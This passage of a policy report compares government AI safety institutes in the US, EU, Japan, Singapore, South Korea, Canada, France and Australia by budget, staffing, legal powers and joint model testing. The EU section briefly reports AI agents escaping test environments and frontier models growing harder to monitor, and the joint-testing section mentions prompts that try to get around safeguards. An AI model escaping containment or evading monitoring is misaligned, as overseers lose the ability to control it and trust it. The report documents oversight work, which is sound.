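The centre is very likely short of money. Its budget has been flat for three years while models have improved quickly, and both Obernolte and Kratsios say it needs more. But the shortage doesn't explain why Burns was removed and the reports stopped in 2026, and Transformer doubts that even a budget as large as the UK institute's would give the centre enough authority. The best test will come if Congress pays for the 34 new posts. If NIST then fills them and the centre tests many more models, money was the main obstacle.

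Two separate news reports found that testing continued after the publishing stopped, which is also good evidence that some of the work has moved out of public view. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research group, worries that the administration now leaves model safety to secret executive decisions, at the expense of privacy and civil rights. The centre could answer part of this criticism without revealing anything dangerous by publishing the number of models it has tested and giving Congress the details in private; if it can't produce that number, the testing has probably shrunk.

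Predictions are the main evidence that the centre will benefit from being closer to the president. Some of the people the Associated Press interviewed expect it to gain prominence and perhaps money, and Kratsios, who may now supervise its senior staff, has publicly supported a larger budget. So far the centre has no permanent director, and Congress has not increased its budget. Moving three senior people out of a staff of about 30 could also weaken its testing. A permanent director and a larger budget for 2027 would suggest that the centre has real influence, and a case in which its findings changed a decision about a model would be stronger evidence.

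Critics also fear that the White House could soften findings to please the industry. The UK institute tests many of the same American models, so if the centre starts publishing again, researchers can check its results against the institute's and ask for an explanation if only the institute finds a model dangerous.

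## What does the EU AI Office gain from having legal powers?

The EU AI Office can order a developer to answer its questions, open a model to testing or withdraw it from the European market. The UK institute has none of these powers. The EU office's powers took effect on 2 August 2026. By late November it had sent companies two rounds of questions but had not announced a test of any model. Testing takes specialists, and the office's safety unit has only about 38 people.

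### A regulator with a small safety unit

The office is part of DG CONNECT, the digital department of the European Commission, the EU's executive. It enforces the AI Act, the EU's main AI law, for general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. Every company that provides such a model in the EU must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Companies with the most advanced models must also deal with "systemic" risks. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes these as risks of large-scale harm, such as from cyber-attacks, biological weapons or loss of control.

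Enforcement is only part of the office's job. The European Commission's *European AI Office* lists six units, several of which promote AI in fields such as robotics and health. The AI Safety unit most resembles a safety institute. It checks how companies assess and reduce systemic risks, and it presumably does most of the office's work on benchmarks and other tools for evaluating models.

A Commission official put the office's staff at 145 in July 2026, with 38 in the safety unit and 34 in the regulation and compliance unit, according to Soares (2026) in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. According to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, had earlier told the European Parliament that the safety unit had more than 40 people,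 most with technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. She did not give an exact share. "Most" of 38 means at least 20 people, so the UK institute has between two and a half and five times as many technical staff.

The UK institute is also larger overall. It reported about 250 employees in August 2025, about 90 of them technical, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. The "roughly 100 employees" in the 2026 New York Times report were therefore probably only the technical staff.

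The office's budget is harder to establish. The usual figure of €46.5 million dates from 2024 and covers the cost of setting the office up, so it isn't comparable with the UK institute's £66 million for a single year. It wasn't all new money. Euronews (2024) reported that the Commission told diplomats in early 2024 that it wasn't counting on additional funds in the EU's long-term budget, which runs to 2027. The Commission doesn't seem to have published a newer total.

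Salaries advertised in 2025, which ranged from $55,000 to $120,000 a year, give a rough idea of the AI Office's present costs. At those rates, 145 employees would cost about €7 million to €15 million a year, including €2 million to €4 million for the safety unit. The true cost is higher because these figures leave out pensions, compute, contractors and senior officials' pay.

### From a request for information to a fine

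The rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2026. It now has four main powers, shown below in the order it would normally use them.

| Article of the AI Act | What the Commission can do | Publicly known use by late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Request documents and information | Requests in August, further questions in November |
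| 92 | Evaluate a model and demand access to it | None |
| 93 | Require changes, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model | None |
| 101 | Fine the company | None |

When the Commission requests information under Article 91, it must state the legal basis and purpose, set a deadline and warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Under Article 92, the Commission can evaluate the model itself if the answers don't show whether the company complies, or if it is investigating a systemic risk. It can demand access through a programming interface or other technical means, and can ask for source code.

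Article 93 lets the Commission order a company to comply with the rules, reduce a risk, or restrict or withdraw its model. But the Commission can order a company to reduce a systemic risk only if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". The office's legal power therefore depends partly on its technical skill. If its testers can't show that a model is dangerous, or a company can show that their methods are flawed, the Commission will struggle to justify the order.

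The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of the company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The 3% is higher for any company with a turnover above €500 million, so a developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The 7% maximum that Transformer gave applies to prohibited uses of AI, such as systems that manipulate people in harmful ways, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*.

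A developer doesn't need the office's approval to release a model, and the office can order a model withdrawn only from the European market.

Companies can show that they comply with the AI Act by following a voluntary code of practice. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed it. Meta has not, but it still has to obey the Act.

### What the office has done since August

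The office sent its first formal requests for information within a month of getting its powers. Mondaq dates them to 29 August, while Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August. The 24th is more likely, because 29 August was a Saturday.

In one set of requests, the Commission asked some of the most advanced developers, which it didn't name, how they protect their models, use outside experts to test them and monitor them after release. It sent the other set to more than 30 companies that had not published a detailed summary of their training data or joined informal talks with the office.

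The documents, headed "Simple request for information", concerned AI models. Such requests come under Article 91, and a company that doesn't supply the information risks a fine. Mondaq explains, however, that companies may ignore a simple request about certain AI *systems*, the products that companies build on models. The advanced developers replied, and in early November the office was still analysing their answers.

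On 6 November the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about AI agents that had escaped from test environments, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). It asked how many incidents there had been, which had affected Europe and what the companies had changed as a result. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, 2026).

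The Act already requires companies to report serious incidents, and Virkkunen confirmed that OpenAI and Anthropic had done so. But she told journalists in Lisbon that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She thought the companies sometimes didn't know what their own agents were doing. A legal duty to report doesn't help much in such cases, because a company can't report an incident it hasn't noticed. An evaluator who has access to the model and its logs, and knows what to look for, might notice it.

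Virkkunen described information requests as the usual first step and said formal investigations were possible. Several campaign groups want the office to move faster. In an open letter to EU leaders in November, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain asked the Commission to follow its requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and market withdrawals.

The Commission also has political reasons for caution. In July it announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law, and President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament who worked on the AI Act, sees a risk that Washington will treat enforcement of the Act as an attack on American commercial interests, according to Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis*.

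### Who would carry out an evaluation?

Developers do most of the testing under the Act. They must assess their own models and bring in outside experts for very capable ones. The office then checks the work. This lets a small office cover many companies, but it has to trust much of what they report. The November letter objected that the most demanding rules depend on companies' own declarations. It asked the EU to build the capacity to verify those declarations, for example by checking evaluation results and the amount of compute used.

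To get its own results, the office could use its safety unit or appoint independent experts under Article 92. It can also call on the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, and on a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts. Anthropic has offered ENISA access to its Mythos model. The panel first met shortly before enforcement began, and its members are advisers rather than full-time testers.

It isn't clear how much testing the Commission will contract out. Contractors could start sooner than new employees, and the office wouldn't have to pay them according to its salary scales. But officials would still have to decide what to test, judge whether the contractor had got the model to perform at its full ability, and defend the result if the developer disputed it. Few organisations can test frontier models, and some also work for the developers, so the office would have to check for conflicts of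 interest.

The UK institute was testing Mythos Preview by agreement in April 2026, when the EU's powers weren't yet in force. The revelations about the model led Piotr Müller, a Polish member of the European Parliament, to ask whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its rules. The UK institute had the skills to test models, but it couldn't test Mythos 5.1 because it never received it. A government that wants dependable tests therefore needs both a right of access and staff who can do the testing. So far, neither Britain nor the EU has shown that it has both.

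### Why the office struggles to hire

The office's pay is good by the standards of most European employers but low for AI specialists. Its 2025 job advertisements offered up to $120,000, compared with about $195,000 at the UK institute, although low taxes for EU staff narrow the gap. András Baneth, a consultant on EU staffing, told Transformer that the Commission's rigid pay scales make it hard to attract people from companies.

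Nationality rules also limit whom the office can hire. Its staff must be EU citizens, and it faces informal pressure to balance hiring across the 27 member states. The UK institute can hire people of nearly any nationality for many technical jobs. The office's recruitment takes months, and some applicants accept other jobs while they wait. At least two employees left the office for the UK institute in 2025. The office has still attracted strong people, including Friederike Grosse-Holz, who came from the UK institute, and Jan Brauner, a researcher from Oxford.

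The AI Office's safety unit had no permanent head from mid-2024 until the end of 2025, when the Commission chose Matthieu Delescluse (Bertuzzi, 2025, *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office*). Delescluse has a doctorate in neuroscience and long experience of EU technology policy, but no direct background in AI safety, according to tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*. The post of lead scientific adviser was still vacant a year after applications closed in December 2024. Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, has since filled it.

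The office has also grown more slowly than planned. In autumn 2025 it had just over 125 staff and intended to recruit another 35 by the end of the year, for a total of about 160. In July 2026 it had 145.

Pour Demain recommended that the AI Office have at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. The office's critics think even that would be too few. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, wants at least 200 people in the safety and compliance units alone. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reported in October that the criticism had continued after enforcement began. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter control of AI.

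The Commission responds that most of the safety unit is technically qualified, that other EU bodies support it and that more staff are coming. It has proposed hiring 38 more people for the new enforcement work if the 2027 EU budget funds them. Politis put the number at about 40, spread across the safety and compliance units, which together had 71 people. If the Commission fills all of those posts, the two units will have about 111 people, which is more than a quarter below Pour Demain's target and slightly more than half of Voss's. Many of the new employees may be lawyers or policy officers, who can't run an evaluation.

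Until then the office has to choose its cases. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, an AI risk management group, estimates that only about 35 people work on enforcement and wants them to concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models. Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology warns against focusing only on cybersecurity and loss of control just because those risks are in the headlines. She wants enforcement to cover the full range of risks, which would leave fewer people to work on each one. The office has already challenged more than 30 companies over their training data alone.

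## What do the institutes in Canada, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and France do with smaller means?

The institutes in Canada, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and France mainly write guides, fund research and adapt tests to their own languages and industries. They have few people who test models, and none of the five appears to get frontier models before release as regularly as the UK institute does. Japan has the most ambitious plans. In April 2026, its Cabinet Office (内閣府) explained in *AISI機能強化の方向性（案）* how ¥8.8 billion (£44 million at the paper's rate of ¥200 to the pound) should strengthen an institute that then had 31 people.

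In the table, "unclear" doesn't mean zero.

| Country | Start | Host | Money | Staff | Access to unreleased models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | November 2024 | Federal innovation department | C$50 million over five years | Unclear | Undecided at launch |
| Japan | February 2024 | IPA, a government technology agency | Supplementary budgets of ¥380 million (2024) and ¥8.8 billion (2025) | 31 in April 2026, some with posts elsewhere | Agreement with Anthropic that doesn't list early access |
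| Singapore | May 2024 | Digital Trust Centre at a university | S$50 million over five years for the whole centre | Unclear | Unclear |
| South Korea | November 2024 | ETRI, a state research laboratory | Unclear share of ₩27.4 billion planned for AI safety and trust in 2027 | About 30 researchers in January 2026; 6 model evaluators in September | Unclear |
| France | January 2025 | Two government offices coordinate four existing bodies | Unclear | Employees of the four bodies | Unclear |

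### Canada: more than half the money for outside researchers

Canada's institute belongs to the federal innovation department. According to the Government of Canada's *Canada launches Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024), its initial budget is C$50 million over five years, or C$10 million (roughly £5 million) a year. That is less than a tenth of what the UK institute planned to spend in 2026/27.

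More than half of the money goes to CIFAR, a research charity that already runs Canada's national AI strategy. CIFAR announced that it would receive C$27 million for applied research and for projects that academics propose. The other C$23 million has to cover the institute's office and the projects that the government chooses, which the National Research Council carries out. If both sums cover the same five years, CIFAR gets an average of C$5.4 million a year, which leaves C$4.6 million a year for the office and the government's projects. The UK institute has about £660,000 for each technical employee, and at that rate C$4.6 million would support about four people. It is unclear how many people the Canadian institute employs.

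CIFAR's programme awarded C$2.4 million in 2025, its first year (Davidson, 2026, *A Year of Impact for AI Safety in Canada*). This is less than half of the yearly average, but a slow start is normal because a new grant programme has to choose projects before it can fund them.

In June 2025 CIFAR made its first awards, giving ten projects C$100,000 each for one year (Brooks, 2025, *CIFAR announces first AI safety Catalyst Grants under new national program*). Each project can support up to two postdoctoral researchers. A project that hires two has at most C$50,000 for each, before it pays for any compute. The immediate result was therefore ten very small research teams, and any findings about AI models would come later.

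The co-directors of the Canadian institute's research programme wanted to build a community of AI safety researchers (Lowey, 2025). They planned to start with known and emerging risks and leave aside the possibility that AI much more intelligent than people could threaten humanity's survival. Canada has since funded some work closer to that subject. In July 2025 it joined the UK institute's Alignment Project, which funds research on making AI behave as intended (Government of Canada, 2025). Japan's Cabinet Office put the joint fund at about ¥3 billion, or £15 million. The UK institute gives the same total for its own grants, so its figure may include partners' money.

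The Canadian institute's mandate includes testing, but at the launch a senior official told The Logic that Ottawa hadn't decided which risks to test for or whether to ask for models before release. The institute has since taken part in the international network's joint tests, but its own testing is less clear. It is abbreviated CAISI, as the US centre was after its first change of name, so a budget or headcount for "CAISI" may belong to either country.

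### Japan: a small secretariat with large plans

Japan opened its institute, J-AISI, in February 2024, three months after Britain. The secretariat is in the IPA, an agency that answers to the industry ministry and the Digital Agency. Twelve ministries and agencies and five technical bodies, including the IPA, take part in the work, according to J-AISI (2026). A council led by the Cabinet Office reviews government policy on AI safety, while a steering committee under the director reviews the institute's projects. The director, Akiko Murakami, is also the chief data officer of Sompo, a large insurance group.

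Many people therefore have a say in the institute, but few work there full time. The 31 staff in April 2026 included people who also had posts at the IPA or at RIKEN, a state research organisation, but the Cabinet Office didn't say how many.

Japan's Cabinet Office concluded that the country's AI safety institute lacked the research staff and equipment to build its own evaluation tools or evaluate models, so the institute had mostly written guides for companies. It relied on work by its partners and had recently begun to hire contractors. For example, the National Institute of Informatics built a dataset for making Japanese-language models safer, and the technology company NEC helped to build a tool that automatically checks for harmful answers. The institute released both under its own name. It had not examined models for backdoors, hidden faults that someone can trigger later, or for attempts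 to steer users' opinions.

The industry ministry had reached a similar conclusion in January in *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）の抜本的機能強化の推進* (経済産業省, 2026), and also blamed a shortage of staff and money. Officials had a reason to stress the weaknesses, because both documents make a case for expansion. But governments seldom admit that their own institute can't yet do its central task, so the conclusion is probably right.

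The tool and the guides are still useful because a Japanese company can now run the institute's checks on its own product without designing them first. In the fiscal year to March 2026, the institute released its evaluation tool and test data as open-source software, according to J-AISI's *AISIの活動状況（2025年度）*. It also tried its red-teaming method on a prototype AI system and used the results to add detailed steps to its guide. The open-source release doesn't show which commercial models pass.

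In December 2025, a draft of the Japanese government's AI plan called for the institute's staff to double "immediately" from about 30, according to Asia News Network's *Japanese government plans to double staff tasked with checking AI safety*. On 19 December, a committee of the ruling Liberal Democratic Party also asked for 60 people, with secondees from every ministry and salaries above the civil service scale. The same day, Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi told ministers to aim for 200, as in Britain.

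The Cabinet Office plans to grow more slowly, to 60 people in the fiscal year to March 2027 and 100 by March 2029, and gives no date for reaching 200. Even 200 people might not match the British testing team, because many of the UK institute's staff aren't technical.

The government has also asked ministries to lend 13 officials for one or two years each. Three would handle management and one foreign relations. Five would work on guidelines and certification for fields such as health care and robotics, three on security, and one on a survey of how people use AI. Few of these jobs involve testing a model. The institute is recruiting researchers and engineers separately, and those hires will matter more.

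The institute's rise to 60 staff remains unconfirmed, because its June 2026 presentation gives no headcount. The draft of Japan's revised AI policy guidelines from the same month gave it a larger role in evaluating advanced models, according to Computer Weekly's *Japan revises AI strategy amid frontier AI threats* (2026). The cabinet adopted the revised guidelines in July, and they call for a much stronger institute, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Revises AI Policy Guidelines to Bolster Cybersecurity*.

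Money is no longer the obvious obstacle for Japan's institute, since the ¥8.8 billion is 23 times the previous year's ¥380 million supplement. If the institute spent it all in one year with 60 staff, it would have about £730,000 per employee, compared with £264,000 at the UK institute (£66 million divided among the roughly 250 people it had in August 2025). Most of the Japanese money must therefore go to equipment and outside work. The Cabinet Office mentions a test environment, computing resources and a contract with AIST, a state research institute, to study the safety of robots that work alongside people.

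A supplementary budget also provides money only once. The governing party wants regular grants from the Cabinet Office and the industry ministry, but the law would first have to change to make the Cabinet Office one of the institute's supervising bodies. Until then, the institute may find it hard to offer researchers long contracts.

Its access to models depends on agreements, as in Britain. On 29 October 2025 it signed a memorandum with Anthropic on sharing evaluation methods, developing tools and benchmarks, and discussing future technology. The Cabinet Office's summary doesn't mention unreleased models. The government hopes to evaluate new products from companies that sign such memorandums, but the institute must first build the means to do so.

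### Singapore: a university centre with a second job

On 22 May 2024, Singapore made an existing body, the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University (NTU), its AI safety institute, according to NTU's *Digital Trust Center designated as Singapore's AI Safety Institute* (2024). The centre works with the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), the government agency for the digital economy.

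Its funding began well before that, on 1 October 2022, with S$50 million from the IMDA and the National Research Foundation, according to the Digital Trust Centre's *About Us* page. The Edge Singapore reported that the money would cover five years. That averages S$10 million (roughly £6 million) a year, and the grant should run out around September 2027. The $37 million that Araujo and colleagues listed for Singapore in 2024 is presumably the same grant in US dollars.

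Only part of the centre's funding can count as an AI safety budget, because the centre does research on digital trust in general and trains people for that industry. The share for AI safety is unclear. The number of staff is also unclear, and depends on whether one includes university researchers and IMDA officials who spend some of their time on the institute's work.

The Digital Trust Centre's *About us* page lists four areas of interest: testing, safer model design, the reliability of AI-generated content, and policy. A university is a good host for this programme because it already has researchers and students, and it can publish methods that a security agency might keep secret. But a university centre has a weaker claim to classified information, which matters for tests on weapons or cyber-attacks. That may be one reason Singapore has concentrated on languages and everyday harms. Its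 most visible work is leading joint tests, for which it could use open-weight models without asking a developer for early access.

### South Korea: a legal basis but six evaluators

South Korea opened its institute on 27 November 2024 within the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI), a large state laboratory. The institute planned to start with 10 ETRI employees and some secondees, and to add about 20 people after 2025, according to Asia Business Daily's *Government to Open AI Safety Research Institute in November*. Its three divisions cover policy, evaluation and technology.

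By January 2026 South Korea's institute had about 30 researchers. About 30 researchers attended a four-day workshop with 11 American officials and scientists on how AI might help people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, as described in Korea AISI's *[워크숍 업데이트] 인공지능안전연구소와 미국 전문가, CBRN 분야 AI 안보 관련 논의 개최* (2026). The US centre and two American national laboratories took part.

Most of those 30 don't test models. In September 2026 the business newspaper 이데일리 reported in *AI 안전 평가 인력 英 200명·美 34명…한국은 고작 ‘6명’* (2026) that only six people did technical evaluations, compared with 200 in Britain and 34 in the United States, and that the Korean institute's budget and compute lagged behind Japan's. The British figure is almost certainly for the whole institute, but even compared with the 100 or so technical staff in London, the ratio is about 17 to 1. A year earlier, the Korean director,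 Kim Myung-joo, told Yoo (2025) in *Global AI safety bodies shifting focus to security risks* that he planned to expand testing with sharply higher funding for 2026.

The institute's own budget is unclear. The science ministry plans to spend ₩27.4 billion, roughly £14 million, on AI safety and trust in 2027, according to 이데일리's *與이주희 "AI 가속페달만 밟나" 질타…과기부, 12월 안전대책 발표(종합)* (2026), but the institute will get only part of this because it covers the whole field. Lee Ju-hee, a member of the governing party, complained that the ministry wanted to spend 224 times as much on AI performance and infrastructure (박, 2026, *AI 침해·해킹 지속되는데…안전 예산, 성능·인프라와 224배 격차*). The low absolute sum is a stronger complaint than the ratio, because data centres cost far more than testers in any country. The ministry promised to announce new safety measures in December.

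The Korean institute has a firmer legal basis than the British one because the AI Basic Act provides for it. Parliament passed the act in December 2024, and it took effect in January 2026. According to the Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act*, it calls on the science minister to establish, designate or operate an institute that studies AI risks. In the current text of the act (Ministry of Science and ICT, 2026), Article 12 covers the institute, and Article 32 requires developers of the largest models to assess and reduce risks and report the results to the minister. The ministry holds the enforcement powers, and the institute can supply the expertise it needs to judge those reports. Six evaluators could check a few reports in depth, but this would take up most of their time.

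Much of the institute's published work needs no access to models. Its fourth forecast report, summarised in Korea AISI's *네 번째 AI 안전 예측 보고서 발표* (2026), analysed news coverage from February to April 2026. The researchers treated the news as a network of connected terms and ranked them by the strength of their links, by their links to other important terms, and by how often they connected terms that were otherwise far apart. "Governance" came first on all three measures. In each of the previous three reports, the leading term had come first on only two.

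The institute interprets this as a shift from asking who leads AI safety to asking how to make it work. Experts then used the results to sketch possible futures, including one in which governments rely on continuous monitoring. Because the method tracks what journalists are writing about, it can't show whether any model has become more dangerous. A single large event or new law could also change the ranking.

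The institute also wants to be useful to the public. Shortly before its second anniversary, Kim told 김 (2026), in the interview *김명주 AI안전연구소장 "AI 위험은 이제 시작, 쓰지 않은 사람도 피해자 된다*, that people need somewhere to take new worries about AI, and that even those who don't use it can become its victims. Handling such worries is a reasonable task for a government body, but it would compete with model testing for the same 30 people.

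### France: a joint name for four existing bodies

The French government created INESIA, the national institute for the evaluation and security of AI, on 31 January 2025, shortly before the Paris AI summit. The office that coordinates defence and national security for the prime minister steers the institute together with the economy ministry's department for business.

INESIA has no separate legal status. It brings together four bodies that already had relevant staff:

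- ANSSI, the national cybersecurity agency
- Inria, the national research institute for computer science
- LNE, the state laboratory for measurement and product testing
- PEReN, a government team of data scientists that helps regulators examine digital platforms

The tasks of France's INESIA are to analyse systemic risks, especially to national security, to support AI regulation, and to evaluate the performance and reliability of models. The testers stay on the payrolls of its four member bodies, which makes it hard to isolate INESIA's budget or headcount. Adding up the four bodies' budgets would greatly overstate INESIA's, because most of their work has nothing to do with frontier models.

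INESIA began by coordinating the work of four bodies. This gave foreign institutes one partner in France instead of four, and it let the bodies combine their different skills, such as LNE's expertise in making measurements repeatable and ANSSI's knowledge of what an attacker would try. Coordination costs little and can begin quickly. But each body still has its own management and priorities, and if ANSSI faces a major cyber-attack, its experts will presumably work on that first.

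Japan's Cabinet Office grouped France with the EU as an example of a strategy based on law and market rules. The EU AI Office already has enforcement powers, so INESIA doesn't need its own, but it could add testers to a European system that has too few. So far, its clearest contribution to work on advanced models has been taking part in the network's joint tests, although it is difficult to say whether the four bodies would have joined them without INESIA.

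### What the joint tests found about test design

Members of the international network carried out three joint testing exercises between November 2024 and July 2025. Teams from the United States, Britain and Singapore ran the first as a pilot. They tested Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.1 405B on academic knowledge, on work in several languages, and on whether it invented facts instead of relying on a document it was given. They mainly wanted to find out where their methods differed.

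Singapore led the second exercise, in February 2025. Nine members took part: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the UK. They tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2, in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. The teams translated more than 6,000 prompts, which covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to get around a model's safeguards. An AI model scored the answers, and people checked them.

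The safeguards varied in strength by language and type of harm. The teams also found that the test itself could create such differences, because a literal translation may make a plausible request sound odd or refer to a law or custom that doesn't exist in the country. Automatic scores matched human scores more often in some cases than in others, and the human scorers needed clearer instructions on what counted as a safe answer.

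An invented example shows how much the scorer matters. Suppose a model answers safely 90% of the time in both English and Telugu. If the scorer misjudges 5% of the safe answers and 5% of the unsafe ones in English, the measured safety rate is 86%. If both error rates are 15% in Telugu, the measured rate is 78%. The model would look eight points less safe in Telugu although it behaves the same in both.

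Sample size also limits what the exercise could show. If spread evenly, the 6,000 prompts come to 600 per language, or 120 for each type of harm in each language. With only 120 answers per language from one model, a difference between safety rates of 90% and 85% in two languages could easily be due to chance. A developer can learn much about where to improve its safeguards only from larger gaps, or from gaps that recur across both models.

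The third exercise, in July 2025, covered AI agents, which use tools to carry out tasks instead of only answering questions. Singapore led the tests on fraud and on leaks of sensitive information, and the UK institute led those on cyber-attacks. The teams tested both open and closed models on tasks from public benchmarks. They focused on problems of method and didn't try to rank the models.

Agents make those problems worse. A tester has to decide which tools an agent gets, how many steps it may take and how often it can try again. An agent that fails after 20 steps might succeed after 50. One that never completes a fraud may have been stopped by a broken tool rather than its safeguards, so someone has to read the record of what it did. The network's July 2026 guidance on which settings to hold constant addresses the same difficulty.

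Japan's Cabinet Office credits Japan with leading the network's work on joint testing, though Singapore led much of the testing itself. Both can be true because one member can organise the programme while another runs an exercise.

### Specialisation or repetition of London's work?

The language tests are the best evidence that small institutes can contribute by specialising. The UK institute can pay for translations, but it can't easily tell whether a Korean prompt sounds natural or whether a Japanese answer would help someone break a Japanese law. If a native speaker needs three minutes to check an answer, checking the 1,200 answers that two models give to 600 prompts takes 60 hours, which even an institute with six evaluators can manage.

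These institutes can also draw on local industries. Japan has working groups on health care and robotics, and its study of robots that work with people builds on expertise that the UK institute probably lacks. The Korean institute has published the International AI Safety Report in Korean and added examples from its own country, according to Korea AISI's *2025년 국제 인공지능 안전 보고서 한국어 버전 공개* (2026). The translation brings existing findings to officials and companies that might not have read them in English.

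The small institutes also work on subjects that larger ones cover. Japan's plan includes tests on chemical and biological weapons, which the UK institute has studied for years, as well as on deepfakes and copyright. In 2025, Kim described a general shift among institutes towards security risks such as malicious use. If they all make this shift, they will compete for the same few experts and ask the same developers for the same access.

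Japan's Cabinet Office distinguishes three approaches. The British and American governments build their own tests, Europe relies on rules, and Singapore, Canada and South Korea rely on practical guidance and outside researchers. Japan wants to combine the best parts of all three. During the consultation on this plan, participants sensibly advised the institute, which has 60 people, to set priorities that fit its resources and timetable.

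Some repeated testing is still worth funding, because a second team can find mistakes in the first team's test, and the joint exercises showed how easily mistakes arise. Governments also have reason to worry about depending on one foreign tester. When Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from the UK institute, any country planning to rely on the British results would have had none. Japan's revised guidelines warn against depending too much on particular countries or companies for AI.

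But a second institute is an alternative only if it has its own access to the model. Japan's memorandum with Anthropic is also voluntary, and an American decision to keep a model from foreigners would affect Japan's institute as much as the UK's. Repeating tests on public models is easier to arrange and can still expose errors in method.

It makes sense for one institute to do most of the work on expensive tests whose results don't depend on the country, such as an attack on a simulated company network, and for another to repeat a sample. The small institutes could then spend their time on languages, local laws and particular industries. This division of work depends on how much the UK institute can share. Britain has offered its expertise to other countries, but the institute's staff work under strict non-disclosure agreements, and a partner that sees only a published summary can't check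 the result or adapt the test.

The small institutes can also divide work among themselves. Researchers and engineers from the Japanese and Korean institutes held their first joint technical workshop on 8 and 9 October 2026, according to *日韓のAI安全機関が初の合同技術会合* (春夏冬, 2026). Thirty people took part, and the Korean institute presented its red-teaming of models that handle images as well as text. If the Japanese institute can use that method instead of developing its own, its engineers can spend the time on robots.

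## What do the newest institutes, such as those of Australia and India, start with?

The newest institutes start with a small budget, a few specialists and a lot of help from partners. Australia's opened in June 2026 with A$29.8 million (about £16 million) over four years. By mid-July it had a head, some technical staff and two research projects, but its only publications were reports and joint tests to which Australia had contributed. India's began with university research projects, some of which were older than the institute.

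A new institute goes through roughly six stages, though the order varies. The government announces it, funds it, appoints a head and hires people who can test models. Developers then give it access to their models, and it publishes its findings. Most of the publicity comes with the announcement, before the institute has any testing staff.

### Australia: from a promise to an opening

Australia promised an institute at the Seoul summit in May 2024 and announced one on 25 November 2025. *Establishment of Australian AI Safety Institute*, the official release by industry minister Tim Ayres and assistant minister for technology Andrew Charlton, gave it the task of evaluating new AI capabilities, sharing information and supporting timely action on risks.

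The ministers announced the institute without saying how big it would be. In *Doorstop on funding an AI Safety Institute*, Ayres (2025) promised that it would be "funded to do its job properly" but left the sum to the mid-year budget update. When a radio interviewer asked about the cost and the number of staff, Ayres gave neither. His department was still putting its plans to him in December. In *Establishing the Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2026), a submission released under freedom of information law, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources asked ministers to note its approach by 8 December, 13 days after the announcement.

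Ayres expected the institute to be running early in 2026, but it opened on 2 June, according to Digital Watch's *Australia launches AI Safety Institute to boost trust in AI adoption*. In his *Speech to AFR AI Summit* that day, Charlton presented it as part of an effort to win public trust, without which he thought an Australian AI industry would stall. He cited a survey of 47 countries in which Australians were the least likely to believe that AI's benefits outweigh its risks, with only 30% saying so.

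### What A$29.8 million buys

In its December 2025 budget update, the Australian Government allocated the institute A$3.6 million for 2025–26, A$10.5 million for 2026–27, A$7.8 million for 2027–28 and A$8.0 million for 2028–29, followed by A$7.9 million a year. Australia's financial year ends on 30 June, so the institute was open for only the last four weeks of 2025–26. The budget falls by about a quarter after 2026–27, presumably because that year includes some of the cost of setting up.

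The permanent A$7.9 million matters as much as the headline total, because researchers may hesitate to join a body whose funding will end. Canada's institute and Singapore's centre both have fixed-term grants.

Published totals range from A$29.4 million to A$29.9 million, a negligible difference. iTnews' *Gov backs its own AI adoption with $225m* wrongly reported almost A$30 million *a year* for four years, which is four times the real budget. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Table Request from Canavan to Secretary DISR*, a table prepared for senators, confirms A$29.8 million for the whole period.

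Critics soon compared the Australian institute's funding with that of institutes in other countries. Weatherall (2026), in *Australia's government has woken up to the risks of AI*, cited about A$460 million for the UK institute in the 2025 Spending Review, about A$11 million a year for Singapore's and about A$50 million over five years for Canada's. The UK figure is the £240 million for the four years from April 2026, which implies an exchange rate of about A$1.92 to the pound. At that rate, the Australian institute has £5.5 million in 2026–27, about one-eleventh of the UK institute's planned £60 million.

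Australia's total is smaller than Canada's, but only about C$4.6 million a year of the Canadian money stays with the government. Weatherall treats the two countries' dollars as roughly equal. On that basis, Australia could afford more testers than Canada if it keeps most of its money in the department. The budget papers don't show how much will go to grants and contractors.

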